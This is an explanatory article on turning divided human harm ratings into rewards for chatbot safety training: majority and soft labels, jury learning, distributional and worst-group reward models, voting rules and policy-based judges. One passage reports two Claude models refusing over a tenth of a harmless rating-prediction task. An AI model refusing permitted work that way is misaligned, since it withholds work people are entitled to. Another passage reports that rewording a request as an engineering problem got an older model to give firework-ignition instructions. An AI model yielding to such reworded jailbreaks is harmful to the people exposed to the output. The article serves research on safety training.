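The last column assumes that before training the chatbot gave this reply half the time and refused the other half. It uses Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of training, in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward). β, which is 10 in this table, sets how strongly training favours high rewards.

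The raters' answers are the same in every row, so the rule for combining them determines whether the chatbot learns to answer. Small differences in reward can also have large effects. With a β of 50, the soft label's reward of +0.1 would make the chatbot answer 99% of the time.

### Majority labels and dropped items

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI developers reduce split preferences to the majority's choice before training and treat the rest as noise. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe another problem with majority labels. If different panels label two posts that contain the same phrase, one majority may call it offensive and the other may not, so the model receives contradictory labels even though each rater was consistent.

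The reward also depends on the size of the panel. A random panel of five would call the lock reply unsafe 68% of the time. A judge trained on many similar replies, each with its own panel of five, would settle on a score of about 0.68, and the reward would be +0.02. With 101 raters per reply, the score would be about 0.98 and the reward −0.28. Hiring more raters would therefore teach the chatbot to refuse, even if nobody's opinion changed.

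Some developers drop contested items from the training set instead. The lock reply then has no label, but the chatbot will still write replies like it, and the judge will still score them by extrapolating from clear cases. If the closest examples are guides to burglary, the judge might give the reply 0.9, for a reward of −0.2. If they are guides to household repairs, it might give 0.1, for a reward of +0.6, and nobody would have chosen either result. If the developers also drop contested items from the test set, they won't see the problem when they measure the judge's accuracy.

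A milder option is to keep contested items but give them less weight. Davani and colleagues cite earlier work that penalised a model more for errors on unanimous items than on disputed ones. The lock reply keeps its label under this method, but when the judge can't fit every label, it will lose accuracy on the disputed ones first.

### Soft labels

A soft label uses the unsafe share itself as the target. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is well suited to this. If a share *p* of raters call a reply unsafe and the judge predicts *q*, the average loss is:

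−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

For the lock reply, where *p* is 0.6, the loss is 0.98 if the judge's prediction *q* is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5 and 0.67 if it is 0.6. The slope of the loss is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Training therefore moves the judge's prediction toward *p*, the share of labels that are "unsafe".

Developers get the same result if they never calculate the share and instead include every rater's vote as a separate training example, because the individual losses add up to the same total. They end up with soft labels without planning to, as long as they don't round the judge's scores afterwards.

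*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single model trained on everyone's preferences learns the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the data. In the lock example, the reward becomes negative if people who have been burgled make up more than two-thirds of the panel.

Some evidence suggests that keeping the split among annotators helps. Davani and colleagues cite a study by Fornaciari and colleagues in which predicting the split as a side task improved a model's performance, even on tagging parts of speech. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues compared the safety classifier WildGuard with people's harm ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.364 using its probability of harm and 0.403 using its yes-or-no verdict. Rounding the probability to a verdict lost information, but neither score is good, since random guesses had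 an error of 0.386.

The main weakness of soft labels is that the unsafe share measures how many people object, not how bad the harm would be. A crude joke and a partial recipe for a poison could both have an unsafe share of 0.6, and both would lose 0.6 from their reward. The share is also noisy when panels are small. In about a third of random panels of five, at least four members would call the lock reply unsafe, making its reward negative.

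### One model per rater, and a chosen jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that a soft label doesn't record who disagrees or why. Someone designing a forum filter may care more about the opinions of the people the abuse targets than about the overall percentage.

Developers can preserve disagreement between raters by modelling each rater separately. Davani and colleagues built a classifier with a separate output for each rater on top of a shared language model. One of their datasets has 27,665 social media posts and 18 raters, with about three labels per post. The model learns each rater's habits from the posts that person labelled and predicts how they would label the rest.

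Across seven yes-or-no tasks, one on hate speech and six on emotions, this approach matched or beat a model trained on majority labels. But the classifier's last step is a majority vote among the predicted raters, so the lock reply would still get −0.3. The predicted split may be more useful than the final label. It tracked real disagreement better than standard estimates of a model's confidence did. Davani and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to send an item to a person.

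Gordon and colleagues replace that vote with a jury whose members the developer chooses. Their system works as follows:

1. The developer sets the make-up of the jury, for example six men and six women.
2. The system draws many juries with that make-up from the raters in the dataset.
3. It predicts how each juror would rate the new text and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. It reports the median of those averages.

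For the lock reply, a jury of 12 with seven burgled members would have an expected unsafe share of 0.65, which gives a reward of +0.05. With nine burgled members, the share would be 0.75 and the reward −0.05. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, so a developer can see how close it was.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries to judge toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White members and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members found among the dataset's raters. They changed 14% of the verdicts. The system that predicted each juror's rating had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

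The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. The method also can't include anyone who isn't in the dataset, and it gives whoever picks the jury the same power as whoever recruits a panel. Its advantage is that the choice of jury is explicit and easy to change later. By modelling individuals, it also avoids treating a group as unanimous, which matters because group membership predicts individual labels poorly.

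*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes grouping raters by how often they agree, then training one model per cluster instead of one per rater. It reports better results than with either majority labels or individual models. In the lock example, this might separate the raters who usually object to such replies from those who usually don't, whether or not they had been burgled. The developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each cluster.

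### Predicting one person's ratings

PluriHarms directly tests whether a judge can learn one person's standards. Li and colleagues split its 150 prompts into 100 examples and 50 test prompts. They showed a language model either one person's ratings of the examples or the panel's average ratings of them, then asked it to predict that person's ratings of the 50 test prompts. The table gives the average error, where 0.2 means 20 points on the original scale of 0 to 100.

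| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.263 |
| The panel's average ratings | 0.254 |
| A written summary of the person's values, based on their ratings | 0.233 |
| The person's own ratings | 0.196 |

A person's own ratings reduced the error by 23% compared with average ratings. Average ratings were only slightly better than no ratings, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1, with errors of 0.195 and 0.256. The summary of a person's values worked less well than the ratings it came from, so a few sentences about someone's beliefs probably miss much of what shapes their answers.

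An error of 20 points is still large. Some of it may be impossible to remove, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that these raters sometimes gave very different scores to prompts with nearly the same meaning. Two of the Claude models that Li and colleagues tested also refused more than a tenth of the requests, although the task was only to predict a rating. Few users would rate 100 prompts before using a chatbot.

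Even if a judge could predict exactly how every rater would label the lock reply, the developers would still have to choose between rewards of −0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and +0.4. Predicting the ratings is a statistical problem, but choosing a reward also requires deciding how much each person's rating should count, and therefore whom the chatbot serves and who bears the risk.

### Reward models that output a distribution

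Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or how the rater understood the question. Their reward models output a probability distribution over possible scores for each reply.

For the lock reply, such a model would ideally give a 60% chance of −0.3, the reward for someone who calls it unsafe, and a 40% chance of +0.7. The average is +0.1, the same as with a soft label. But the developers can also see that the reply is contested, and if they want to be cautious, they can train on the low end of the range, −0.3.

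Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the reward model had no information about which standard applied to each pair. They then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model | Labels used in training | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters on which reply was more helpful |
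|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the distribution nearly halved the ordinary model's rate of preferring harmful replies but lowered helpfulness by two points. The gain came from the caution of using the low end, since using the distribution's average score did worse than the ordinary model. In a second version of the method, using the low end reduced the rate only to 20.3%.

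The disagreement in this test was between two questions, not between people with different values, so the results may not carry over to split harm labels. Extreme caution also lets a tiny minority of raters veto a reply. If only 2% of raters called a reply unsafe, the lowest 1% of its scores would still be −0.3, even if those raters had clicked the wrong button.

### Training for the worst-off group

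Chakraborty and colleagues draw on the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as it can for whoever is worst off. Their method first sorts raters into clusters by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then updating each model on its own cluster. It then trains the chatbot in rounds, each time finding the cluster with the lowest average reward and improving the chatbot for that cluster.

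The method identifies the worst-off group from its average reward over all prompts, not from a single reply. If burgled raters are the worst-off group, the lock reply's reward is −0.2 and the chatbot learns to refuse. If the chatbot already refuses so much that the more lenient group is worse off, training uses that group's reward of +0.4 and the chatbot learns to answer.

To show why a single reward model isn't enough, Chakraborty and colleagues trained one on preferences from two simulated groups and varied their sizes.

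| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Each test item is a choice between two replies, so guessing would score about 50%. Once the majority was twice as large, the model did no better than guessing for the minority.

In one comparison, a chatbot trained for the worst-off group did better than one given ordinary training on the 10:1 mixture. GPT-4 judged the first chatbot's replies better than the untrained model's 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% under ordinary training. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, following instructions that gave the groups clearly different preferences. The method sorted all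 the simulated raters into the right cluster after four rounds, which would probably be much harder with real people.

The method also assumes that developers can compare rewards between groups. If each group's reward model has its own arbitrary scale, the group with the lowest reward may not be the one the chatbot serves worst. A small cluster with extreme preferences, or a cluster of careless raters, could also determine much of what the chatbot learns.

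### Voting rules inside reward models

Many developers ask raters to compare replies instead of labelling them unsafe. Combining these comparisons is a voting problem, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, shows that reasonable rules can produce different winners.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 23 voters and three options. Here the options are a detailed reply to the lock question, a vague reply and a refusal.

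| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Detailed | Vague | Refusal |
| 4 | Detailed | Refusal | Vague |
| 9 | Vague | Refusal | Detailed |
| 4 | Refusal | Detailed | Vague |
| 2 | Refusal | Vague | Detailed |

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The refusal wins with 25 points, ahead of the vague reply with 24 and the detailed one with 20.
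- Instant run-off removes the option with the fewest first places, which is the refusal. The detailed reply then beats the vague one by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. The detailed reply beats the vague one, the vague one beats the refusal, and the refusal beats the detailed reply. The method breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, which leaves the vague reply in first place.

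Developers who train an ordinary reward model on comparisons are implicitly using the Borda count. The standard method assumes that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends on the difference between their scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, these scores rank replies by how often a random rater prefers each one to a random alternative, which is the Borda order. A reward model trained on these 23 raters' comparisons would therefore rank the refusal first.

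If developers replace each split comparison with the majority's choice before training, the rule becomes Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each reply wins. In this example, each reply wins one, so all three tie.

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count also favours replies that are broadly acceptable over ones with strong supporters and strong opponents, which can make a chatbot bland. Near-copies of a reply can change the result too. If the comparisons included two wordings of the vague reply, and raters were evenly split between them, the vague reply would beat the refusal by 35.5 points to 35, although nobody's opinion had changed. Chatbots produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen by accident.

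Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the nine raters who prefer the vague reply falsely rank the refusal last, the refusal drops to 23 points and the vague reply wins with 24. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but members of an organised campaign in a public consultation might.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. Reward learning teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons alone.

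No voting rule avoids every problem. Arrow's theorem, from the 1950s, applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more options, a rule that always follows a unanimous preference and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two must copy one person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers must relax a condition, usually the requirement to ignore other options when comparing two. Developers can use social choice theory to identify what each rule gives up, but they still have to decide which loss matters least.

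### What developers do in practice

AI developers increasingly rely on an AI judge that applies written principles, rather than on raters' votes on individual replies. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the judge reads a prompt, two replies and some principles, then chooses the better reply. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the judge's probability of choosing each reply becomes the training target.

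That probability looks like a soft label, but a value of 0.6 would mean that one AI judge was 60% sure, not that 60% of people agreed. The judge could be 95% sure about a reply that divides the public evenly. Human disagreement enters when people choose the principles, which the method's developers said they first did "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research. That disagreement has mostly disappeared by the time the judge compares two replies.

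OpenAI's safe-completions training, used for GPT-5, also starts from a written policy for each type of harm. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, a model reads the policy and a prompt and writes an example reply, and a judge model given the same policy removes unsafe examples. The reply can be a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second stage, the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the graded safety score.

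Suppose the judge gives the lock reply a safety score of 0.5. The reply's reward is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. A refusal that tells the user how to find a locksmith might score 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.4 and training favours it. Because the safety scores grade severity, a reply that divides raters can get the same reward as one they all consider a minor violation.

The policy also changed what people can disagree about. OpenAI's earlier rules on crime depended on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing. The newer ones depend on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For example, a chatbot may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but not in detail. The change should reduce disagreements about who is asking, such as the one between the chemistry teacher and the toxicologist. People can still disagree about how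 much help is "material", which the policy's writers and the judge now decide.

The change made GPT-5 less sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues asked two models how to ignite a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 gave full instructions when the question was worded like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the engineering version and offered safer help instead. In a controlled experiment on two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completions model was safer than the other on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones.

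The helpfulness results cover only replies that the grader labeled safe, so they leave out contested replies labeled unsafe, even those that were useful to people who saw no harm in them. OpenAI also wrote the grading policy, so the experiment can't show whether the public would consider the same replies unsafe.

Developers have also asked the public to help write the rules, as in Anthropic's consultation of about 1,000 Americans. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing representative participants as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect or delegate to representatives. These methods could give outsiders a say in the rules, but the organisers would still need a way to combine their answers.

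Suppose the organisers keep only principles that win a majority in both groups of raters, and that people's votes match their harm labels. The principle "chatbots should not give replies like this one" wins 90% of the burgled group but 30% of the other group, so it fails. The opposite principle wins 10% and 70%, so it fails too. The final rules would include no principle about such replies, and the AI judge would have to score them by interpreting more general principles or relying on its own training.
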